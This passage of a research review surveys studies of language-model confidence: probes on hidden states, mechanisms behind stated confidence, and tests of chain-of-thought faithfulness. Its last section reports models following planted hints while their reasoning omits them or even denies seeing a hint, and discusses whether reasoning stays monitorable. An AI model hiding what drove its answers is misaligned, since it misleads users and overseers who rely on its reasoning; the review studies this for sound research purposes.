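In the 8B forecaster, the probe ranks answers no better than the stated confidence does. The probe's only advantage is its better scale, which rescaling the stated numbers might also have achieved. The probes have similar AUROCs in all three models, but the stated confidence is considerably more informative in the forecaster than in the other two. Training may have already taught the forecaster to use the available information when stating its confidence, although the models also differ in other ways.

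In the GLM models, some of the probe's advantage could come from the text of the response. The researchers cut off each response before its final answer, but the chain of thought often already contained a draft answer or a probability. After they removed such responses, the probe's AUROC advantage was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (95% confidence interval 0.069 to 0.149) and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, where the interval included zero. The evidence that the probe ranks better is therefore clear only for GLM-4.5-Air.

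For mathematics, they trained probes on problems from the MATH dataset and tested them on 580 attempts at harder competition problems. In ordinary Qwen3-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.752 for token probabilities, and an ECE of 0.083, compared with 0.270 for rescaled token probabilities. They then repeated the test on a Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence. The probe still had the highest AUROC (0.929, against 0.865 for token probabilities), but the model's stated confidence, after rescaling, had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). A probe may therefore add little to the calibration of a model that has already learned to state its confidence well.

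A probe trained on trivia also ranks mathematical answers well, but its confidence estimates for them are poorly calibrated. Xi and colleagues applied their TriviaQA probe, without refitting it, to Qwen3-14B's answers to the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500. The probe's AUROC was 0.864, compared with 0.638 for stated confidence, but its ECE was 0.398, compared with 0.045. The model was right 94% of the time, so if the probe was underconfident at every level, its average confidence estimate was only about 0.55. Stated confidence had a low ECE largely because a model that always states high confidence looks well calibrated when it is nearly always right.

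### Recognising hard questions

Some of a probe's AUROC comes from telling easy questions from hard ones. Suppose a model is right on 90% of its attempts at easy questions and 10% of its attempts at an equal number of hard ones. A probe that outputs 0.9 for every easy question and 0.1 for every hard one is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.90. But it gives every attempt at a question the same score, so its AUROC within each question is 0.5.

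Real probes do slightly better than this. Xi and colleagues' probe of Qwen3-14B had a within-question AUROC of 0.65, with results ranging from 0.74 on TriviaQA to 0.56 on SimpleQA. Ranking answers by how often the model repeated them did almost as well (0.64), and stated confidence did worse (0.60). For Ministral-3-8B, repetition did better than the probe (0.67 versus 0.64).

The probe was also tested as a way to choose answers. Out of 32 responses from Qwen3-14B to each TriviaQA question, the one with the highest probe reading was right on 77.8% of questions, and the most common answer was right on 77.1%. At least one of the 32 was right on 87.9% of questions, so for about 10% of questions the probe selected a wrong answer when a right one was available. On NQ-open, the probe did worse than taking the most common answer, with 45.8% against 49.2%.

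Much of the signal is present before the model starts reasoning. In the 8B forecaster, probes limited to the prompt reached an AUROC of about 0.76. Sarfati and colleagues also found that this model answered 86% to 94% of questions correctly when the articles mentioned the correct answer, but only 26% to 33% when they didn't. So a probe could rank forecasts quite well by detecting whether the articles contain a likely answer.

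Even as an estimate of difficulty, a well-calibrated probe can be far off on individual questions. For Qwen3-14B, Xi and colleagues averaged the probe's readings over ten responses to each question and compared the result with the model's accuracy on that question. The typical error was 0.19, whereas estimating accuracy from the share of correct answers among ten graded responses gave a typical error of 0.08. The probe's readings were too close to the middle, averaging 0.95 or higher on 42% of the questions, while the model's measured accuracy was that high on 58%. Such errors barely affect ECE because they can cancel out across questions.

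### Confident misconceptions

A warning would be most useful when a model is consistently wrong. Xi and colleagues looked for such cases in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They asked Qwen3-14B each question with the options in four orders, so the correct option appeared once in each position. They then grouped the questions by the model's most common answer in each order, using a probe trained on other MMLU questions.

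| Answer across the four orders | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Average probe reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same right answer | 99% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Answer changes | 42% | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Same wrong answer | 4% | 0.89 | 0.67 |

The probe gives lower readings for stable wrong answers than for stable right ones, so it partly distinguishes the two. But it gives higher readings for stable wrong answers than for changing ones, which are right ten times as often. Checking only the answers with low readings would therefore miss many of the stable wrong answers.

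The probe's ECE on this test was only 0.030. A reading of 0.67 is calibrated if a third of all the answers that get it are wrong, even though it looks much too high when you consider only those wrong answers. The probe can't separate these misconceptions from correct answers with similar readings, and rescaling the readings wouldn't change that.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether the result is true. On this account, when a model has learned a falsehood and repeats it, its hidden states largely overlap with those for correct answers, and standard detection methods fail. Answers the model makes up have distinctive hidden states and are much easier to detect.

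### The dispute over hidden knowledge

Some researchers make a stronger claim, that a model can encode the correct answer but give a different one. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, trained a linear classifier on the hidden states at the tokens of the exact answer and detected errors better than existing methods. They concluded that models encode information about the truthfulness of their output. But their classifiers worked across tasks only when the tasks required similar skills, which is evidence against a single, universal signal of truth.

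*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines the claim precisely. A scoring method's *knowledge* of a question is the share of all pairs of a right and a wrong answer in which it scores the right answer higher. A model has *hidden knowledge* if a score based on its hidden states ranks more pairs correctly than any score based on its token probabilities.

The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if the model hadn't produced it. They then compared a linear probe with three scores based on token probabilities: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct.

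The probe ranked answers better in all three models, with an average relative advantage of 40%, ranging from 14% in Llama to 57% in Gemma. On 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy by 12% relative to greedy decoding.

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*. They first reproduced an experiment by Azaria and Mitchell, in which a probe classifies sentences such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34" as true or false. For Llama 2-7b, the probe on the best layer again averaged 83% accuracy. But the false sentences were made by random substitution, which often produces absurd sentences that the model would never write itself.

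They therefore built a test by asking Llama 2-7b and OPT-6.7b each TriviaQA question ten times and keeping only the questions that a model got right about half the time. This made a question's difficulty almost useless for predicting whether an answer was correct. The probes' average accuracy fell to between 55% and 59%, where guessing would give about 50%.

These results are less contradictory than they look. Gekhman and colleagues compare the probe with the model's token probabilities, while Servedio and colleagues compare it with chance, and a weak probe can still beat token probabilities if they are weaker. The tests also used different answers, questions and models. In Gekhman and colleagues' test, the wrong answers included many that the model rarely gives, and the probe was trained on the same four kinds of question it was tested on. In Servedio and colleagues' test, right and wrong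 answers were about equally common, the questions covered many subjects, and the models were older.

Xi and colleagues measured a within-question AUROC of 0.65, which is consistent with both studies because it is above chance and above the figure for stated confidence, but still low. Good calibration does not depend on settling the dispute. Hidden knowledge in this sense means distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question, while a probe can greatly reduce calibration error just by identifying which questions the model tends to get wrong.

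### The model's own estimate or a new prediction?

A probe can use a model's hidden states to predict whether the model's answer is correct, even if nothing in the model represents doubt. The probe learns from answers marked correct or incorrect, so it can use anything in the hidden states that helps predict correctness, including the topic. A successful probe therefore doesn't establish Miao and Ungar's claim that models already have the information they need to state their confidence faithfully but fail to use it.

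One test is whether another model's hidden states predict a model's correctness as well as its own do. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using hidden states from the end of the question. Some probes used the model's own states, and others used those of a different model reading the same question. Only the model's own states could contain private information, such as whether it had recalled a fact.

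On the full test sets, outside probes did as well as probes of the model's own hidden states for all three models tested on mathematics, and for two of the three on factual questions. But models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. These three did so on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so evidence that one model would succeed was also good evidence that another would.

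The researchers therefore looked separately at questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states now had an advantage of about 5%, which was statistically significant for every combination of model and dataset. The advantage grew from the early and middle layers onward, as one would expect if it came from retrieving facts. On mathematical questions, they still had no advantage.

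This comparison puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. If Gemma's hidden states partly reflect whether Gemma will be right, they help to predict Llama's results when both models are right or both are wrong, but they make the prediction worse on questions where exactly one is right. The 5% may therefore overstate how much a model's own hidden states add. It is still evidence of private information, because this disadvantage arises only if hidden states reflect their own model's chances of being right. It seems that another model could supply the rest of the information a probe uses.

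A probe's reading can also differ from internal confidence estimated by sampling. Xi and colleagues compared the two on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. On 134 of them, the probe's reading was far higher than the agreement among Qwen3-14B's answers, averaging 0.84 compared with 0.39. The model was right 77% of the time on these questions. Agreement so far below accuracy suggests that the sampling method counted different wordings of the right answer as different answers. On 23 other questions, the probe's reading was far lower than the agreement. There, the probe was about 0.2 too low and the agreement about 0.2 too high. When the two estimates differ this much, matching stated confidence to the probe would move it away from the sampling estimate.

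Two further tests would show more about what a probe measures. Researchers could teach a model facts that it used to get wrong, as in the earlier biographies example, and see whether the old probe's readings rise. They could also change the hidden state along the probe's direction and see whether the model declines more questions or states a lower confidence. The steering experiments on Gemma 3 27B showed that a confidence signal can influence whether a model answers, but the model may not use a direction fitted to an answer key.

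## How does a model produce the confidence it states?

Probes can't show where a stated confidence comes from, so three studies from 2026 changed or traced the model's internal calculations, and they reached different conclusions. Kumaran and colleagues argue that the model rates its answer as soon as the answer is complete and retrieves that rating when later prompted for it. Zhao and colleagues trace overconfidence to a small set of components that raise the stated confidence whether or not the answer is right. Miao and Ungar argue that the model has a good estimate of its own accuracy but bases its stated confidence on a separate signal.

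### A rating stored after the answer

Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question, the answer it had given earlier and a list of ten confidence classes, and told it to reply with one class and no reasoning. They focused on two tokens, the line break right after the answer and the colon at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its rating. A token's hidden state can draw only on earlier text, so the hidden state at the line break can't reflect the request for a rating, which comes later. If that hidden state helps determine the rating, the model must have evaluated the answer before the request. Otherwise, the model would have to work out its confidence at the final colon by looking back at the question and answer.

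They changed the hidden state at the line break in four ways:

| Intervention | What the researchers did | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Added or subtracted the average difference between 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence trials | Moved it up or down, most strongly at layers 21–25 of 62 |
| Patching | Scrambled the answer, then restored the original hidden state at the line break | Recovered 24% of the lost confidence |
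| Noising | Replaced the hidden state with an average over many trials | Partly disrupted it |
| Swapping | Inserted the hidden state from another trial | Moved it towards the other trial's rating |

The same changes had almost no effect when the researchers made them one token later. Steering at the final colon worked only at later layers (30 to 35), as one would expect if the rating reaches the colon from the line break.

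They then traced the route by blocking attention, which stops one token from receiving information from another. They used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the final colon's attention to the line break changed about 21% of the ratings. Blocking its attention to the question and the answer changed about 10%, no more than a control block did. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, and the effect appeared at earlier layers. So information from the answer moves first to the hidden state at the line break and then to the final colon.

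This is good evidence for a stored rating, but other routes must exist, and Kumaran and colleagues call the stored rating only the dominant pathway. Restoring the line break recovered only a quarter of the lost confidence. In the longer prompt with ten classes, cutting the final colon off from the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information also passed through the roughly hundred tokens in between. In the reasoning model Magistral Small, averaging out the line break also had no effect, because the end of the chain of thought held much of the same information.

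It is also less certain that the rating forms while the model writes its answer. In these experiments, Gemma read a finished answer, in a prompt that began by saying it would see an answer it had given before. The prompt that originally produced the answer was different, and hidden states depend on all the earlier text, so Gemma's hidden states may have been different when it wrote the answer. The experiments establish that Gemma evaluates an answer it is reading before the prompt mentions confidence.

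Large edits can also disturb a model in ways unrelated to confidence. Kumaran and colleagues checked for this using the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Hidden states at the line break in different trials normally have cosines of at least 0.998. Weak steering stayed within that range (0.999), but strong steering fell outside it (0.992 to 0.994), although the paper describes all its edits as within the natural range. The control one token later is a better check, because edits of the same size there did not change the rating.

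#### More than token probabilities

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, rather than just storing a summary of how probable the answer's tokens were. Six summaries of those probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%. Steering at the last token before the answer, where the model produces the answer's first token, had no effect.

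The 10% depends on how one measures token probabilities. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text before them. The AUROC of the token probabilities was 0.57 after a bare question and 0.76 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Kumaran and colleagues used the prompt that had produced the answer, so their baseline probably wasn't unusually weak.

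However, the extra information didn't make the rating more accurate. Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, against 0.75 for the average token probability. The 38% figure comes from layer 40, well above the layers where steering at the line break worked best, so the model may not use all of that information when it states its confidence.

### Components that raise the number

Zhao and colleagues started from wrong answers, mainly from Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. To measure how strongly the models favored high ratings, the researchers took the average *logit* of six high ratings, such as 85 and 90, and subtracted the average of six low ones. Logits are the scores a model gives to tokens before it converts them into probabilities. Changes in this gap correlated with changes in the stated confidence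 (0.82 in Qwen and 0.73 in Llama).

For each wrong answer, the researchers made a copy of the conversation with the correct answer in its place. The model's confidence rose in some cases, as one would expect, but fell sharply in others. The researchers looked for the source of the overconfidence in the cases where confidence fell.

They estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the fall. In Qwen, the top 3,000 of about 528,000 connections alone reproduced most of the effect, and removing them eliminated 75% to 79% of the logit gap. The most influential components were mostly feed-forward networks in the last third of the layers. Eight of the top ten components on PopQA were also in the top ten on both other datasets. Weakening these components lowers the stated confidence and can improve calibration, which a later section examines.

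#### Any other answer lowers confidence

The correct answer differs from the model's answer in ways other than correctness, so the researchers tried other replacements in Qwen2.5-3B on PopQA. One question asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, which the model had wrongly given as "architect".

| Replacement | Example | Average change in logit gap | Top ten components shared with the original search |
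|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 | 10 |
| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated answer of similar length | board game | −8.68 | 7 |

These changes are in logits, not percentage points of confidence, and the gap started at about 10. A plausible wrong answer lowered the gap nearly as much as the correct one, and an absurd answer lowered it slightly more, so the components hardly respond to correctness in these cases. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the components raise confidence in whatever answer the model has given.

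The researchers' choice of cases limits this conclusion. They kept only the questions where the correct answer lowered confidence, which favoured questions on which the model had given its own answer an unusually high rating. Almost any other answer would then get a lower one. A search on the excluded cases, where the correct answer *raised* confidence, found a completely different top ten, so the model may have other components that do respond to correctness.

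They also used the same cases to search for the components that produce the answer. Only three of the top ten components for stated confidence were also in the top ten for answering. This fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that the model evaluates an answer separately from producing it, although Zhao and colleagues judge that evaluation much more harshly.

### How much does the answer matter?

*ADVICE* (Seo, Lim and Kim, 2025) argues that a model's stated confidence hardly depends on its answer, though there must be some dependence if any replacement can change the rating this much. The researchers sampled up to 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and compared the probabilities that Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each possible rating after different answers. For many pairs of answers, the probabilities were nearly identical. When the researchers replaced the answer with padding tokens,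 Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B still gave high ratings. The paper identifies this "answer-independence" as a primary cause of overconfidence.

Zhao and colleagues cite this as support for their own account, but the two findings are different. A rating that doesn't depend on the answer wouldn't change when "priest" replaces "architect", whereas a rating that doesn't depend on the answer's correctness could change a great deal, as long as it changed about as much for "politician". Both results can be right, because Seo and colleagues also found a minority of answer pairs with very different ratings, and Zhao and colleagues deliberately selected such cases.

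Kim and Kang tested correctness without that selection. They supplied answers to five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and had each model write only its confidence. Stated confidence barely separated a correct answer from another model's wrong answer to the same question, and it tended to be higher for the model's own wrong answer than for the correct one. Yet when the models rated their own answers across different questions, the average AUROC was 0.70. Much of the link between stated confidence and correctness may therefore come from recognising hard questions, as it does for many probes.

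The results for Gemma 3 27B are harder to reconcile with the idea that stated confidence doesn't depend on the answer. When Kumaran and colleagues scrambled the answer in high-confidence trials, stated confidence fell to the lowest class. But when Seo and colleagues removed the answer in tests of smaller models, confidence stayed high. The difference may come from the models or from the method. The padding tokens used with the smaller models may act like a blank and have no effect, while the averaged token vectors used to scramble Gemma's answers may act like a garbled answer. Applying both methods to the same model would distinguish these explanations.

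#### Training a model to use its answer

Seo and colleagues also trained models to take the answer into account when stating confidence. Each training example paired a right and a wrong answer to the same TriviaQA question. One part of the loss pushed the rating probabilities for the two answers apart, another rewarded higher confidence in the right answer, and a third made the two confidences add up to 1. In Gemma-2-9B, ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.219 to 0.062, and AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.77. On MMLU, which the training didn't include, ECE fell from 0.210 to 0.056. After training, replacing the answer with padding lowered confidence in the two models where it previously had not.

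The training also taught the models which answers deserved high ratings, so these gains don't prove that ignoring the answer caused the original overconfidence. ConfTuner, a method that trains on the Brier score without contrasting two answers, gave Gemma-2-9B a similar ECE on TriviaQA (0.057) and a higher AUROC (0.83). Better evidence comes from training with only the usual language-modelling loss and the term that pushes the ratings apart. That term doesn't specify which answer should get the higher rating, yet this training reduced ECE from 0.230 to 0.086.

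### Two directions at right angles

Miao and Ungar asked models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to rate their confidence without answering. They fitted one probe to the model's empirical accuracy and another to its stated confidence. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the two directions was below 0.04 at every layer. They conclude that the model represents its accuracy and its stated confidence separately, and that it is overconfident because it fails to use its internal information about its accuracy when stating its confidence.

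A cosine near zero is weak evidence that a model represents accuracy and confidence separately, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly orthogonal. In *d* dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√*d*, or about 0.017 for Qwen2.5-7B's 3,584 dimensions. The largest of 28 random cosines, one for each of its layers, would typically be about 0.04. The observed cosines therefore don't show any special arrangement that keeps accuracy and confidence apart.

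Nor does a cosine of zero mean that the two probes give unrelated readings. Suppose a hidden state consists of just two numbers. The accuracy probe reads the first and the confidence probe reads the second, so their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0. Four questions produce these hidden states:

| Question | Accuracy reading | Confidence reading |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 |
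| C | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The two readings have a correlation of 0.97, although the probes are exactly orthogonal. In general, the correlation between the readings of two probes with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ is

*w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₂ / √(*w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₁ × *w*₂ᵀΣ*w*₂),

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers in the hidden states vary together. This equals the cosine if the numbers are uncorrelated and all vary equally, but not in general.

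The choice of direction matters as well. Instead of probe weights, one can take the average hidden state of the high questions minus that of the low ones. In the example, A and B are the high questions on both measures, so both differences are (0.5, 0.4) and their cosine is 1. Miao and Ungar also calculated directions from differences in averages, and the cosine rose to 0.26 at layer 21. (It became strongly negative when the model had to solve the problem in the same response, which the next section discusses.)

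#### A better test of separation

Correlating the two readings, taken from the same hidden states on new questions, would settle whether the signals are statistically related. Miao and Ungar anticipate the objection and report several further tests in an appendix. They extracted ten directions for each quantity and compared the two sets. The average angle between them was 76° to 80°, compared with 79° for random sets. This comparison has the same problem as the cosine, since it doesn't account for how the hidden states vary.

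They regard the removal test as their strongest evidence. After they removed all ten accuracy directions from the hidden states, a probe could still predict stated confidence with 96% to 99% of its original success. But this test would not detect the correlation of 0.97 between the two readings in the two-number example, because deleting the first number leaves the second unchanged and a probe could still predict stated confidence as well as before.

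A more telling test is to predict one quantity using only the *other* quantity's directions. In the two-number example, the accuracy reading would explain 95% of the variation in the confidence reading. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was at most 5.6% and usually below 3%. This supports the claim that the signals are largely separate, at least when the model rates its confidence without answering. They aren't completely unrelated, because the best-matched combinations of five directions from each set had a correlation of up to 0.40. The tests may also have missed some of the overlap, because their accuracy directions captured much less of the variation in accuracy than the main probe did.

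#### Does the model use the accuracy signal?

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that one signal influences the other. Showing that would require steering the model along the accuracy direction, with random directions as a control. Miao and Ungar instead steered along a confidence direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to 86% or lowered it to 18%, so the confidence direction does influence stated confidence.

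But they built that direction by comparing responses to the same question under different instructions, such as telling the model to assume it is probably wrong. Comparing within a question removes the effect of difficulty, as they intended, but it also removes the differences that would make a model more confident about one question than another. The direction may mainly reflect following instructions to sound cautious or confident, and ordinary differences in stated confidence could have another source.

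### Wording, abstention and numbers

The form of the rating also matters. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) tested Qwen3-4B without a chain of thought on short logic stories. In one story, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If the story rules out the red and white boxes, the pencil *is* in the blue box, but if it rules out only the white box, the pencil *might* be in the blue box.

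When the story left the answer open, the model wrongly worded its answer as certain in 14% of cases. When the prompt offered "I don't know" as an option, the model didn't choose it in 27%. When the prompt asked for a score from 1 (uncertain) to 5 (certain), the model gave a 5 in 80%.

To explain the errors, the researchers used *transcoders*, which are trained to stand in for the model's feed-forward networks and break their calculations into separate *features*. They looked for features that were more active in one type of story and pushed the next word towards certainty or doubt. Suppressing the 20 strongest uncertainty features reduced correct hedging from 99% to 0%. Suppressing the 20 strongest certainty features changed nothing, because confident wording relied on a broad set of features that were active in both types of story. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that certainty is the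 model's default and that a small group of features overrides it when the model hedges.

Strengthening the same 20 uncertainty features corrected 32 of 34 errors in wording and 30 of 82 failures to abstain, but only 1 of 241 errors in scores. The researchers suggest that the scores were too firmly set to change, since the model gave "5" an average probability of 0.95 in those cases. The selection method may also have contributed, because it favoured features that affect words such as "might" and "could".

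The prompt for scores was also ambiguous. The model was asked to rate its confidence about the answer to a yes-or-no question, but wasn't asked for the answer itself. It could reasonably give a 5 because it is certain that the story doesn't answer the question, so the 80% may overstate its overconfidence. The interventions still suggest that a mechanism for hedging in words doesn't necessarily control the number a model states.

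### Which disagreements remain

The studies asked for confidence in different ways:

| Study | Models | When the model rates its confidence | Form of the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B, also Qwen2.5-7B and Magistral Small 24B | After its answer | Ten classes, or a number |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, also Qwen2.5-7B | After its answer | 0–99 |
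| Miao and Ungar | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B | Without answering | 0–100 |
| Seo and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B | After its answer | Mainly letters or digits |
| Mazzaccara and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Without answering, for scores | 1–5, hedges or "I don't know" |

Model size can't explain all the differences, because the first three studies all include a version of Qwen2.5-7B. The questions and the form of the rating seem to matter at least as much. Kumaran and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.06 on TriviaQA when the instruction-tuned version chose its confidence from ten classes. Zhao and colleagues measured 0.65 on PopQA when the same version stated its confidence as a number. PopQA's more obscure subjects probably account for part of the gap. Still, an explanation that works in one set-up may not work in the other.

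Miao and Ungar's results can't contradict the claim that a model stores a confidence rating after answering, because they concern models that haven't answered yet and so have no answer to evaluate. *CALIBER* treats a rating given before answering as an estimate of whether the model can solve the problem, and a rating given afterwards as an estimate of whether that particular answer is right. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) proposes asking only beforehand, on the hypothesis that answering a question interferes with judging one's chances of getting it right.

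A model could also have both a stored rating and components that raise the number it states. Kumaran and colleagues found that information moves from the line break to the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues studied what the later layers do. Those layers could turn a stored rating into a number that is too high, but nobody has traced both steps in the same model.

Researchers still disagree about what the stored rating responds to. Kumaran and colleagues call it a sophisticated evaluation of the answer, while Zhao and colleagues find a mechanism that is largely insensitive to correctness. The steering experiments in Gemma can't resolve this disagreement, because the researchers built the steering direction only from trials with correct answers. A direct test would replace Gemma's wrong answers with correct ones and with other plausible wrong ones, without selecting cases by their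 effect on confidence. If the hidden state at the line break responded mainly to the correct replacements, that would favour Kumaran and colleagues' view.

It is also unclear whether the model fails to use a good internal estimate. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) interprets its training results in much the same way as Miao and Ungar, suggesting that calibration training mainly changes how the late layers turn an existing signal into a number. Both accounts assume that the part of the model that states the confidence can use the signal a probe finds.

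### Do models report an internal state?

Lindsey's standard for introspection requires a self-report to be both accurate and grounded in the state it describes. The swaps in Gemma show that its ratings depend on some internal state, but not that this state is the model's uncertainty about the facts. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the process is introspection in a stronger sense.

A model's stated confidence and the probability it gives to "True" when asked whether an answer is correct evidently don't reflect the same internal state. *Not One Belief* (2026) compared the two over the course of a conversation, where they should give similar answers if the model has a single internal confidence to report. Stated confidence moved mainly in Qwen2.5-7B, and it followed the number of turns instead of the evidence. The probability of "True" barely moved when the user repeated the question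 or agreed with the answer, and changed mainly when the user contradicted it.

Stated confidence is often inaccurate as well. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.73, but it was measured using a linear probe on the model's hidden states instead of a written rating. This shows that fine-tuning can produce an accurate estimate inside the model, but it doesn't show that the model can state that estimate.

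## Does the written reasoning show where the confidence came from?

People who use a reasoning model can't inspect its hidden states, but they can often read its chain of thought. If a forecast of 70% follows a paragraph about two news articles, a reader will naturally assume that the articles led to the forecast. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it represents what actually produced the output. Nobody can check the text against the model's entire calculation, so researchers change one thing and see how the output and the text change.

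| Test | What researchers do | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | Add a cue that points to one answer | Whether the text mentions a known influence |
| Removed evidence | Delete a source from the prompt | Whether the text changes when the output does |
| False evidence | Add a misleading source | Whether the text mentions a source that changed the output |
| Shortened reasoning | Cut the text off, or insert a mistake | Whether the answer depends on the text |
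| Forced answer | Make the model answer at once | Whether the prompt had already settled the output |

Most studies apply these tests to answers, and only a few to the confidence a model states.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023. They biased prompts, for instance by attributing an answer to an authority, and found that models followed the bias without mentioning it, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases where reasoning models even wrote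 that they saw no hint.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights. Among answers influenced by the hint, the share whose reasoning mentioned it ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low rates in the Anthropic study aren't typical of all reasoning models. The rates also depend on how researchers classify the responses, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final responses, so a user who sees only the final response would miss most of them.

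Some switches to the hinted answer also happen by chance. Suppose a model changes its answer on 9% of four-option questions when rerun without a hint, and moves to each of the other options equally often. It will then switch to the hinted option 3% of the time by chance. If 12% of all answers switch to that option when the hint is present, a quarter of those switches are due to chance, and reasoning that doesn't mention the hint is accurate in those cases. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. It also plants only wrong answers, on questions the model otherwise gets right.

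Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any readable explanation omits most of the model's calculation. They sampled many responses per question and calculated the chance that at least one of several would mention the hint. With a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, this chance approached 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B at 16 samples. They take the increase with more samples as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But 16 samples would also give a chance of about 0.9 if each response independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, and a user normally reads only one response. Lack of space is also unlikely to explain the omissions in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where the chains that omitted the hint were longer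 than those that mentioned it.

Their other argument is stronger. They separate the effect of a hint into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through the written reasoning. As an invented example, suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises it to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. Removing the hint but keeping the reasoning written under its influence gives 0.60, an indirect effect of 0.50. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three of their smaller models on all three datasets. They used reasoning that their judge model had classified as not mentioning the hint, but the judge found only 31% of the real mentions, so some of that reasoning probably did mention it.

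Even a clean result of this kind would not show the reader why the model favoured its answer. If a model argues for option B because a professor favoured B, the argument may well help produce the answer, but the reader doesn't learn about the professor.

Models have more difficulty using a hint without showing it in their written reasoning when they have to work the hint out. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) gives models hints that they must decode, for example by doing arithmetic and converting the result to a letter. Across eleven models, the reasoning remained informative when using the hint required such a calculation. But stating a confidence seems to require no written work. In the experiments on stored ratings, Gemma 3 27B rated its answers without any reasoning, so a model can base its rating on influences that never appear in its text.

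### Reasoning after the answer is settled

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

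The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. One problem says that 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model continued from the false figure and calculated 6%. That wasn't one of the options, and the model chose 4.67%, so the written reasoning clearly affected its answer. Replacing the reasoning with dots gave no gain in accuracy over answering directly, which is evidence against the idea that models just use the extra tokens for hidden calculation. Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference, so its benefit doesn't seem to depend on information encoded in the exact wording.

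Larger models' answers depended less on their reasoning in most tasks, although *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) notes that this result came from a single family of models. Even when an answer doesn't depend on the reasoning, the reasoning may still be true. Lanham and colleagues point out that a model could choose an answer first and then explain it accurately.

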